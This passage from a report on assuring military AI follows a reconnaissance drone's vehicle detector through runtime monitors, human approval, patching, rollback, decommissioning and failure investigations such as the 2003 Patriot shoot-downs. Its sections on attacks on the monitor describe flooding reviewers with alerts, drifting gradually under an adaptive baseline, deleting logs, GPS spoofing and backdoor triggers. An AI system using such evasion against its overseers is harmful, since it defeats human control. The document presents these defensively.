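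A well-known example is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually calculates whether a standard recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If the aircraft is about to run out of room for that manoeuvre, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. It does not have to judge whether the pilot's flying is sensible.

Suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone that must not cross a border, and a monitor can switch control to a simple backup program that makes a fixed turn away from it. At 30 metres per second, with a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turn carries the drone about 160 metres further towards the border. If the monitor checks once a second, the drone may travel another 30 metres before the turn begins, and its estimated position may be wrong by 50 metres. The switch must therefore happen at least 240 metres before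 the border, plus a margin for wind.

This calculation fails if an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals. The drone could then cross the border while the monitor places it several kilometres inside the permitted area. The monitor needs a second way to estimate position, such as motion sensors. Security testers should attack the monitor as thoroughly as they attack the autopilot.

The detector is harder to protect this way, because no simple, verified program can find trucks. Its backup can only remove the marks and leave the analyst with plain video. That is safe enough when she is searching a valley, but if a drone is warning a convoy of ambushes, its backup has to alert the convoy that the warnings have stopped. A monitor can recognise night with a light meter, but recognising snow may take another learned model. Testers can measure that model's errors, but they can't verify it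 as they would a simple program.

### Human approval

DoD often presents human control as the main safeguard for AI in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a change in US targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine because the official was describing present practice. With monitoring alone, however, a strike would go ahead if the operator was distracted, whereas a requirement for approval would have prevented it.

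Approval also depends on whether people notice the machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when better information is available. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. This is good evidence that adding a machine can make people less watchful, but the size of the effect may differ for trained analysts in a war.

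In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show what training would do. But it suggests that an army should test operators after a short introductory course rather than assume the course has made them more critical.

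Time pressure makes the problem worse. Suppose one officer checks the marks from ten drones, which together produce one mark every 37 seconds, and each check takes 30 seconds. She has enough time on average, but the marks arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, the average mark waits about 65 seconds before she looks at it. With five drones, the wait falls to about ten seconds. A limit of five drones per officer would therefore improve human control more than an order to check carefully.

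Rushed checks can let through many more false marks. In a mission with 19 correct marks and 20 false ones, an officer who rejects 90% of the false marks and none of the correct ones approves 21, of which 90% are correct. If she has time to reject only half of the false marks, she approves 29, of which 66% are correct. A second officer would help only if he looked at the evidence independently, because he may just agree if he sees that his colleague has already approved the mark.

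Richard and colleagues point out that an operator's presence doesn't prove oversight. Testers should therefore plant errors in trials run at the pace the approval allows. The operator also needs information besides the mark, such as the original video, and must be able to refuse without justifying every refusal to a superior.

### A short assurance case

The drone programme now has evidence from several teams. Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate reviewers can each pass a system and still miss a fault that lies between their areas. In their example, penetration testers look for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither notices that a hostile pattern could make the robot move dangerously. An assurance case should make such gaps easier to see because all the evidence has to support one claim.

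For the drone, the top claim could be that in daylight, over open country without snow, until 31 October, analysts can rely on the marks to choose which vehicles to report. Four claims would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 95% of listed vehicles in these conditions | 76 of 77 found in test flights | Test team |
| Every drone carries the detector that the team tested | Signature check at each start | Security team |
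| No known fault lets an intruder change the marks | Penetration test and ATO package | Security team |
| The marks disappear when the drone leaves its limits | 200 trials of the monitor without a failure | Software team |

Suppose that, after the test flights, the security team found a flaw in the program that compresses video before it reaches the detector. They installed a repaired version, which blurs small objects slightly more. All the earlier evidence is still genuine: the test flights produced 76 detections, the model file matches its signature, the flaw is gone and the monitor works. But the detector now receives different images from those it received in the test flights.

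The weakness in the case is an unstated assumption that images in service look like those in the test flights. The security team wouldn't normally measure detection, and the test team may not know about the repair. The programme can check the assumption in an afternoon by running the camera recordings from the test flights through the new software, but only if someone saved them before compression. If the detector now finds only 70 of the 77 vehicles, or 91%, the case no longer supports the top claim. If it still finds 76, the programme can add that result as a fifth row.

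### Staged fielding and expiry

The programme can introduce the drone in stages. In the first, the detector could run during real missions while the analysts work without seeing its marks, so that its mistakes affect nobody. One unit could then use the marks for reporting, followed by all units. Connecting the marks to weapons would be a separate decision with its own tests. Each stage needs a performance threshold and an official who can stop the expansion if the system doesn't meet it.

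The early stages also have to include enough missions to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 30 missions. Twenty missions have only a 49% chance of revealing it, while 100 have a 97% chance. Staged fielding is less effective at revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit, because the enemy may see no reason to develop a net to defeat a detector that only one unit uses, or may save the net until the whole army depends on the detector. The programme should therefore repeat the red-team tests before each large expansion, even if the previous stage went smoothly.

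An approval should also end. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. The approval for the drone could lapse if any of these things happens:

- 31 October arrives, or snow falls earlier.
- The programme changes the model, the camera or the software between them.
- A unit wants to use the drone in another region or look for new types of vehicle.
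- The enemy captures a drone or starts using a pattern that defeats the detector.

Each item needs an owner, because the person who hears about a captured drone may not know that it affects an approval. The owner also needs a plan for when the approval ends. Switching off every drone during a battle could be more dangerous than letting them fly. The ground station could instead warn the programme 60 days ahead and return to plain video if nobody renews the approval.

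DoD has recently adopted time-limited approvals to clear some systems for use faster. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, published by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, appears to be the official announcement of a memo on counter-drone systems. Officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. The services won't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the defence secretary had reissued counter-drone guidance. This was apparently the same memo, so some details may have changed.

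The case for speed is strong when a base has no other protection against drones. But officials who deny a request must send written reasons to a central task force, and the announcement mentions no similar duty for those who approve one. This may encourage officials to approve doubtful cases. The rule on material changes works less well for learned models than for ordinary weapons, because nobody can tell from the size of an update how much it will change a detector's behaviour. If the army used the same rule for its drone, it should count every new model file as a material change until a retest shows otherwise.

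## Monitoring, patching and retraining in service

The drone's approval ends if snow falls or the enemy starts using a pattern that defeats the detector, so someone has to watch for both. The Department of Defense considers the ability to monitor an AI system's performance and security of the utmost importance, but its Tailoring Guide lets an authorising official accept the risk of going without monitoring, provided the official documents the reasons. The guide leaves the department's AI office and each system's owner to decide how often to check performance and what level is too low, so the drone programme has to choose its own figures.

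### What to record

Kapusta and colleagues suggest tracking the model's performance, the operating environment, signs of drift, the system's health and signs of mishaps, and collecting operators' feedback and maintenance records. For the drone, the main records might be these:

| Record | Change worth investigating | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Images, place and weather | The ground is much brighter than in the training images | Whether the detector still finds trucks |
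| Marks and confidence scores | Average confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | Trucks that received no mark |
| Analysts' corrections | Analysts reject 70% of marks instead of 50% | Trucks that the analysts also missed |
| System health | The camera drops 3% of its frames | What the lost frames showed |
| Logins and changes | An engineer's account is active while she is on leave | Misuse that looks like normal work |

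Each log entry needs the time, the drone's number, and the version of the model and settings. Without these, nobody can tell whether a rise in rejections came from snow or a recent update.

The army can collect all of this without knowing what was on the ground. To calculate the detection rate, however, it needs confirmed vehicles, including some that the detector missed, and few are confirmed in combat. Nobody visits most of the places the drone films, and the enemy hides its trucks or moves them before anyone can check. Reviewing the recordings is also slow, because only about one of the 1,961 unmarked objects in a mission is a military vehicle. A reviewer who checked 200 of these objects at random would find it one time in ten.

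Confirmed vehicles may also give a misleading detection rate. If patrols visit only the places the detector marks, they will confirm only vehicles it found, and its detection rate will look like 100% however many it misses. The confirmations have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a patrol's own sightings or a second sensor. The army can also check whether the detector marks its own trucks, since it knows where they are, although this won't reveal that the enemy has started using a new camouflage net.

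### How long it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the programme gets two such confirmed vehicles per mission and wants to know if detection falls from 95% to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (the power of the test). The usual approximation for the number of vehicles is

*n* = [ (1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85) ]² ≈ 43.4

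The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power. With them, the programme needs 44 confirmed vehicles, which takes 22 missions, or about six weeks for a unit that flies every other day. The programme would raise an alarm if the detector missed five or more of the 44. Because misses come in whole numbers, this rule can't match the 5% and 80% exactly, and its actual false-alarm risk is about 7% and its power 81%.

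Large falls show up much sooner than small ones:

| Detection falls from 95% to | Confirmed vehicles needed | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 75 |
| 85% | 44 | 22 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |

These figures assume that the vehicles are independent. If two vehicles confirmed in the same mission have a correlation of 0.3, the number of missions rises from 22 to 29.

Combining results from the whole army is faster, since crews that fly 300 missions a month complete 22 in about two days. But if detection falls to 85% in only one valley, with a tenth of the missions, the army's average falls only to 94%. Noticing that drop would take results from about 3,100 vehicles, or more than five months. The programme should therefore also calculate a rate for each region and expect more false alarms. With 20 regions and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about two rounds out of three will produce at least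 one.

### Early warning from the images

The programme can get a faster warning by checking whether the images have changed. Suppose software sorts images by the brightness of the ground. In the training data, 50% were dark, 40% medium and 10% bright, but on the first snowy mission the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%. One way to compare the two sets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

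Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of each brightness in the two sets, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the sets have identical shares and 1 if no brightness appears in both. The snowy mission scores 0.31, while an ordinary mission with shares of 45%, 43% and 12% scores 0.002. The programme can therefore raise an alarm after one mission without confirming any vehicles.

The score measures a change in the images, which may not affect detection. Pale, dry grass in late summer could raise it even if the detector still finds every truck. A patterned net could cause many misses without raising the score, because a truck 40 pixels long and 20 pixels wide fills less than a thousandth of a one-megapixel image. The score would also stay low if the enemy began moving troops in farm trucks, because the images would still look like the training images even though the right answer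 for a farm truck had changed. An alarm is therefore a good reason to fly over some friendly trucks and see whether the detector finds them, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the detector still works well.

### Telling drift, a fault and an attack apart

NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, led joint guidance with British, Australian and New Zealand partners. The guidance gives a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while large, abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. NSA especially recommends the guidance to defence organisations, so many of them will probably apply the rule.

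The speed of a change in the drone's performance is weak evidence of whether an enemy caused it. Snow can arrive overnight, and NSA's list of causes of drift includes a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would also have an abrupt effect. Dirt builds up slowly on a lens, and an enemy can add nets to a few more trucks each week. If weather and hardware cause 18 abrupt falls in performance for every two that an enemy causes, an abrupt fall has only a 10% chance of being the result of an attack.

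A better procedure tests one part of the system at a time. Before starting, the unit should hide the marks from analysts, stop sending them to any weapon and copy the recent images and logs, which investigators may need later. It can then make these checks, roughly from the quickest to the slowest:

1. Use a separate computer to compare the fingerprints of the model and settings with the approved ones, and read the access records. An unexplained difference suggests an intruder or a maintenance mistake.
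2. Play a stored recording with known vehicles through the drone's computer. If the detector misses vehicles that it found in the acceptance test, the problem is in the computer or its software.
3. Fly a second drone over the same ground. If only the first drone does badly, its camera or a connector is probably at fault.
4. Park a friendly truck where the detector missed an enemy one. If the detector misses the friendly truck too, the snow or the light is the likely cause.
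5. If it finds the friendly truck, look at which enemy vehicles it misses. If they all belong to one unit or have the same covering, suspect a net or the trigger of a backdoor.

The checks may not identify the cause. A net and a backdoor trigger produce the same results, and a dirty lens may make the effect of snow worse. But the unit can often act before it knows the full cause. If the first two checks find nothing wrong, an intruder is less likely to be controlling the marks, and the unit can restore them for analysts with a warning that a blank screen is weak evidence that no vehicles are present. This may well be better than leaving the marks off, since a detector that still finds 85% of vehicles is worth using if analysts find only 70% by eye. Marks should not go to weapons again until someone has found the cause and testers have confirmed the repair.

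### Attacks on the monitor

The Department of Defense warns that attackers may flood an AI system with junk data, or send inputs that make monitoring more expensive. Suppose the drone's monitor passes unusual images to staff who can review 40 a day, and the enemy spreads coloured tarpaulins over enough fields to cause 400 alerts in one day. An image of a new net then has only about a 10% chance of review that day. Tired staff may also raise the alert threshold, as the enemy intends. Software can group near-identical alerts, and staff can keep some of their time for images picked at random, so that the enemy doesn't decide everything they look at.

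An enemy can also evade a monitor by changing its inputs gradually. Richard and colleagues describe monitors for AI agents, some of which compare recent behaviour with a baseline that adapts over time. If the drone's monitor compared each week's count of unusual objects with the previous week's and ignored changes below 5%, the enemy could raise the count by 4% a week and double it in 18 weeks without an alert. The programme should also compare each week's count with a fixed baseline from the acceptance tests.

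An intruder might delete the records, so the drone should send copies of the most important ones to a separate computer where nobody on the drone's network can change them. That computer should also raise an alert when expected records stop arriving. Ordinary jamming will set off the same alert, so an alert is a reason to start the checks above rather than proof of a break-in.

### Security patches and old test results

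Once a supplier publishes a patch for the drone's image-reading library, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit unpatched systems. If the enemy has a 1% chance of succeeding each day, waiting 30 days for new test flights creates a 26% chance of a break-in. The security team therefore wants to install the patch immediately. But every patch weakens the evidence from previous test flights, as in the earlier example of the video-compression program.

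Replaying recorded images can often resolve the conflict here too. If the old and the patched software produce the same marks on 10,000 stored images, the patch probably changes the marks on fewer than 0.03% of such images, and the old detection rate very likely still applies. The team also has to time the patched software on the drone's own computer, because a patch can delay the marks by a second without changing them. If both tests together take two days, the chance of a break-in during that time is about 2%.

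AI tools can write patches quickly, but people still have to check them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical for security or safety. As a result, review may become the slowest step in patching.

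Retraining takes longer to check because it is supposed to change the detector's marks. The Department of Defense wants programmes to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service, and NSA calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. New data from the field can easily make the detector worse. If the developer uses the detector's own marks as labels, every missed truck is labelled as background in the training set, and the next version becomes more likely to miss similar trucks. People therefore have to label at least the images from conditions in which the detector has performed poorly.

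### Releasing and withdrawing an update

An update should first pass regression tests on recorded vehicles. In the earlier retraining example, the new version found 30 vehicles that the old one had missed but missed 20 that the old one had found. The net gain of ten has a standard error of about √50, or seven, so the new version may be no better. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists continuous testing among its methods, and under the department's manual on operational testing, the independent test data should grow over time. Vehicles that the detector missed in service are good additions, as long as the developer doesn't also train on them.

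The programme should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that passed the full test. If it compares only with the predecessor and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point per update, ten updates could lower detection from 95% to 85% without failing any comparison.

The next step is a canary release, in which a few users get the update before everyone else. If ten of the army's 200 drones run the new version and each flies once a day, they will complete 22 missions in just over two days. That is enough to notice a fall to 85%, but noticing a fall to 90% would take more than a week. The ten drones should fly in different regions and weather, because flights in one quiet valley are weak evidence of how the update will perform elsewhere. For an urgent security patch, the programme may have to shorten this stage, since the other 190 drones remain vulnerable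 until it ends.

If the update fails, the programme needs to roll back to an earlier version. The Department of Defense's manual requires test organisations to support automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. The Tailoring Guide's suggested controls for deployed models include both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. These controls conflict because the programme needs an old version to roll back to, but an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

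The drone could keep one earlier version that has no known serious flaw and refuse to load anything with a lower version number. It should also keep that version's settings, because a confidence threshold of 0.6, for example, may suit the new detector but hide many of the old one's correct detections. Crews should practise a rollback before they need it, ideally during the canary release.

### Full retests and continuous authorisation

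The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria for repeating operational tests after fielding. For the drone, a new model, camera or region should trigger a full retest. So should an alarm from the 44-vehicle check or an unexplained difference in replayed marks. Richard and colleagues point to change control plans, which authorise a limited range of changes in advance. The drone's plan could approve any security patch that leaves the replayed marks unchanged and adds no more than a tenth of a second of delay.

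A continuous ATO applies a similar idea to cybersecurity. The authorising official approves the way a team builds, protects and monitors its system, and the team can then release updates without seeking new authorisation each time. Under its 2022 memorandum on continuous ATOs, the Department of Defense requires three competencies: continuous monitoring of security controls, active cyber defence (the ability to respond to attacks as they happen), and the use of an approved design for developing and delivering software.

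When the Tailoring Guide appeared in July 2025, the department had not yet defined the requirements for AI systems. Those requirements will need to cover performance, which none of the three existing conditions covers. The guide states that a system should need a new authorisation if its risk posture changes, so a continuous ATO for the analysts' drone shouldn't cover a new connection to the artillery network.

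### Agents that change without an update

Richard and colleagues found that monitoring practice is more mature for data than for the behaviour of AI agents, which can change as the agents' memory builds up. One method they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved, including its original memory, and regularly give it a sample of the inputs that the agent in service receives.

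Suppose the brigade's agent recommends the southern road and its frozen copy recommends the northern one. The brigade's agent may be right to differ because it has a record of a bridge on the northern road that collapsed last week, or it may have stored a false report. The comparison gives staff a recommendation to check, but they still have to judge which answer is better.

Rolling back an agent is also harder than rolling back a detector. If an agent has stored a false report, restoring last Monday's copy of its memory removes the report along with every true sighting since then. Deleting only the false report keeps the sightings, but a supply subagent may already have copied the report into its own plan. Staff then have to trace and correct every decision that relied on it, and a convoy may leave before they finish.

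### Units out of contact

A unit without a reliable connection may fly drones with old software for months. Kapusta and colleagues want programmes to verify that only the correct configurations are in use across all deployments, but headquarters can't check a disconnected drone remotely. It should count such a drone as unpatched until someone has checked it.

The unit can still do a lot by itself if it leaves with the current version and one earlier version, the stored recording with known vehicles, the alarm thresholds and written instructions for the checks. A courier can bring patches, and the drone can verify their signatures without a network. An enemy who intercepts the courier could substitute an older file with a genuine signature, which is another reason for the drone to refuse files with low version numbers.

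The most serious problem is a warning that doesn't arrive in time, as when headquarters finds a backdoor in March but the unit doesn't reconnect until June. A signed withdrawal notice is only a few hundred bytes, so it may get through on a link far too weak for a new model file. The drone's software could also hide the marks after 90 days without contact. A shorter limit protects better against a backdoor but is more likely to remove the marks during a battle.

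Passwords involve the same trade-off. The Tailoring Guide suggests setting an expiry time for login details stored on a device, which stops former staff from using them but can also lock out a unit that has been away too long. When the unit returns, it should copy its logs, check the fingerprints and install the patches before connecting its drones to a shared network.

### Working without the detector

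When the programme withdraws the detector, analysts have to search the video by eye. If one analyst can watch video from two drones, ten drones need five analysts. A shift with only two analysts can cover four drones, so the commander should decide beforehand which roads to leave unwatched. Headquarters should also warn units on those roads that they are unwatched, because they may otherwise take its silence to mean that nothing is coming.

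Analysts who always work with the detector's marks will probably get worse at finding vehicles without them. They could work one mission a month with the marks hidden while the detector runs in the background. This would keep them in practice and measure how many vehicles they find unaided, which the programme needs to know when deciding whether a weakened detector is still worth using. It would also supply confirmed vehicle sightings that don't depend on the marks.

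### Decommissioning

When the army retires the detector, it has to deal with every copy of the model, and there may be 250 of them on drones, ground stations, maintenance laptops and contractors' computers. If staff have a 99% chance of erasing each copy properly, there is a 92% chance that at least one survives. An accurate list of copies, kept from the first delivery, is therefore more useful than a thorough search at the end.

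NSA recommends overwriting the data, erasing the storage blocks or destroying the encryption key on equipment that the army will reuse or discard. For data in the cloud, the Department of Defense relies on destroying the keys, which works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the files. The department's disposal list covers training data, parameters, test results, containers and web applications, but doesn't mention logs. The drone programme should add them, because they show where the army flew and what it was looking for.

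The test results may be the most sensitive item, because the red team's report describes weak spots in the detector that an enemy with only the parameters would still have to find. But the army can't destroy everything, because investigators may need the exact model and logs to examine an old strike, and testers will want the recordings of vehicles to test the detector's successor. The army could keep one encrypted archive on a computer with no network connection, with a named owner and a date for reviewing what to delete.

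The programme also has to close the detector's accounts, end its agreements with connected systems and make the drones reject its signature so that nobody can load it again. The programme can't erase the copies on drones that crashed behind enemy lines, so the enemy may have had years to develop patterns that defeat the old detector. If the developer built the successor from the old parameters, the red team should test it against such patterns.

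## Investigating failures and passing on the lessons

An archive of old models and logs is worth keeping only if people use it to find out why something went wrong. Diagnosis in service gets a unit's drones working again within hours or days. Investigators need longer because they must also prevent the same failure in other units, or in the same unit once everyone who remembers it has left.

### The reliability loop and the cyber loop

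Reliability engineers use a routine called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). For the drone's loose camera connector, it would work like this:

1. The crew report that the screen stayed blank, and give the time and the drone's number.
2. The unit grounds the drone and copies its recordings before another flight overwrites them.
3. Engineers look for the cause by shaking the drone on a vibration table until the connector works loose again.
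4. They fit a locking clip.
5. They verify the repair by shaking the drone for much longer than it took to fail the first time.
6. The programme tells the other units, and the army's other 199 drones get the clip.

A repair needs testing before an investigation ends, and a single test is enough only if engineers can produce the fault at will and then show that it has gone. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the defence company Anduril replied to press criticism by describing a software fault, found during checks, that made the launch tube of its Altius drone recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault, and "two days later, Altius flew successfully." But if a fault appears in one launch out of ten, an unrepaired drone also flies successfully nine times out of ten. Engineers would need 22 launches without the fault to show, at 90% confidence,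 that the rate had fallen below one in ten.

Security teams follow a similar routine for cyber incidents. They detect an intrusion, contain it, preserve the evidence, work out how the intruder got in, close that route, restore the system and warn others. They have to act faster because the intruder may still be active. Their first steps can destroy evidence the engineers need, since switching off a computer erases its working memory. The engineers can destroy evidence too, if they replay a mission on the original computer and overwrite the intruder's traces. The unit should therefore copy everything it can before either team starts.

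### Failures that neither team investigates

Suppose the drone misses a truck under a patterned net. The reliability engineers expect the detector to miss one vehicle in 20, so they record no failure. The security team finds normal logins and a model file that matches its fingerprint, so it records no incident. Both teams have followed their rules, but neither checks whether the net caused the miss.

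The army can't investigate every miss in depth. If crews fly 300 missions a month and confirm two vehicles on each, they will learn of about 30 misses a month even when the detector works as specified. But the army can put all the reports in one list, let neither team close a case alone and look for misses that have something in common. For example, if misses were independent and occurred at the specified rate, the detector would miss six of eight trucks from one enemy battalion in only about one of every 2.5 million such groups. Snow could still cause such a pattern, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an enemy was responsible.

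Both teams need the same evidence:

| What to save | What investigators can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Model file, software versions and settings | Whether the drone carried the system that testers approved |
| Images as they reached the model, and as the camera took them | Whether the model failed or received a bad picture |
| System and access logs, with synchronised clocks | Whether a fault or an intruder came first |
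| What the screen showed and what the analyst did | Whether she had a chance to catch the error |

For a language-model agent, the list should also include its memory, the documents it retrieved and every tool request.

The unit also has to keep these records long enough for reports of failures to arrive. A drone that flies once a day and has room for 270 gigabytes of video can hold 30 missions. If a patrol's report of a missed truck takes six weeks to arrive, the drone will already have overwritten the video. Keeping 90 missions would take 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

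### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented example of these problems comes from Patriot, an older US Army air-defence system that fires at missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot used rule-based automation rather than a trained model. Its radar tracked an object, and its computer compared the object's flight with criteria that engineers had written. MIT Technology Review explains that operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.

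The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado on 22 March. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

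Several things had gone wrong beforehand. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

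The British board listed eight contributory factors. US Central Command publicly attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different repairs. Fixing the transponder would protect Tornados from this fault, while narrower criteria would also protect other aircraft whose transponders failed.

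### A correction that failed

A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April, after commanders had changed their procedures following the loss of the Tornado. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who led the service's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the war, describes what happened. Commanders had left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the jet instead.

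The standby rule was a sensible emergency measure, but it gave "ready" a dangerous second meaning, which a rehearsal with a false track might have revealed. The official public summary neither confirms nor contradicts Hawley's explanation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the summary, two batteries mistook the jet for a missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. The article adds that the summary gave no reason for the batteries' mistake.

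### What was known, and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned in 1992 that Patriot crews would trust the automatic mode too much. He also cites anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War and similar errors in later operational tests. His account is partly a defence of his own warning, but a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

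Training had made the problem worse. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that controllers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Defense Science Board added that operators were trained to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, they faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two shoot-downs amount to about one per 20,000 flights, but Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The same base-rate problem makes half of the drone's marks wrong.

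After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because permission would often have come too late to stop a missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so the absence of further accidents is no evidence that the new rule worked.

The US Army announced changes to hardware, software and tactics in December 2004. The British reviewing commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. By 2017, according to Hawley, the US Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened their training, and similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially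 when events did not follow the script.

### Lessons for learned models

Much of this applies to the drone, including the points about the operating envelope, the base rate, and the operator who has no other source of information. Emergency changes to procedures also need testing, because they alter the system as much as new software does.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder with a learned model. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see which ones the Tornado had met, and engineers could then narrow the criteria. A detector has no such criteria, so investigators have to replay the saved image, changing one thing at a time to see when the mark appears. If the programme didn't save the image, they may never find the cause. Retraining the detector on that image may also cause new misses elsewhere.

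### The drone boats of 2025

There is much less public evidence about recent US Navy tests. Reuters obtained videos of a July 2025 test off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the boats. In another test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued and declined medical attention.

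An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but Reuters did not report that this software caused either accident. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

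In November, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported another incident, which took place in May and involved Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a very critical blog post. Crews towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. the next day. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that more than a dozen failed. In a follow-up report, sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, and wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

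According to Chomsky, Anduril confirmed that a software fault left several boats needing a tow, and said that engineers fixed it before testing resumed. The company argues that tests are the right place to find faults. This is a good argument, since a failure in a test does much less harm than one in battle, but it doesn't address the sailors' complaint about how safely people ran the test. The reported reply also doesn't identify the fault or give the number of boats in the retest.

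An automatic stop can cause a collision if the boat is in the path of others, as the July accident shows, so testers need to try emergency behaviour with many boats together. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an automatically generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the accidents to "AI-related malfunctions", but the reporting doesn't establish that a learned model made a mistake.

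The reports also don't give a failure rate. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures of its systems were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those flights. A programme should count its successful tests as well as its failures so that its staff can tell whether failures are becoming rarer.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

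Agencies can also lose lessons by not collecting them, even when nothing is secret or disputed. In its April 2026 report on 13 AI acquisitions, GAO found that the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. Officials said their policies didn't require it, and GAO's review of the policies confirmed this.

The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk because the improvement it offered didn't justify its cost. Officials didn't document what they had learned, although the department had other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff told a supplier that its damage-assessment model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, but they kept no record of this for colleagues who might use the same contract.

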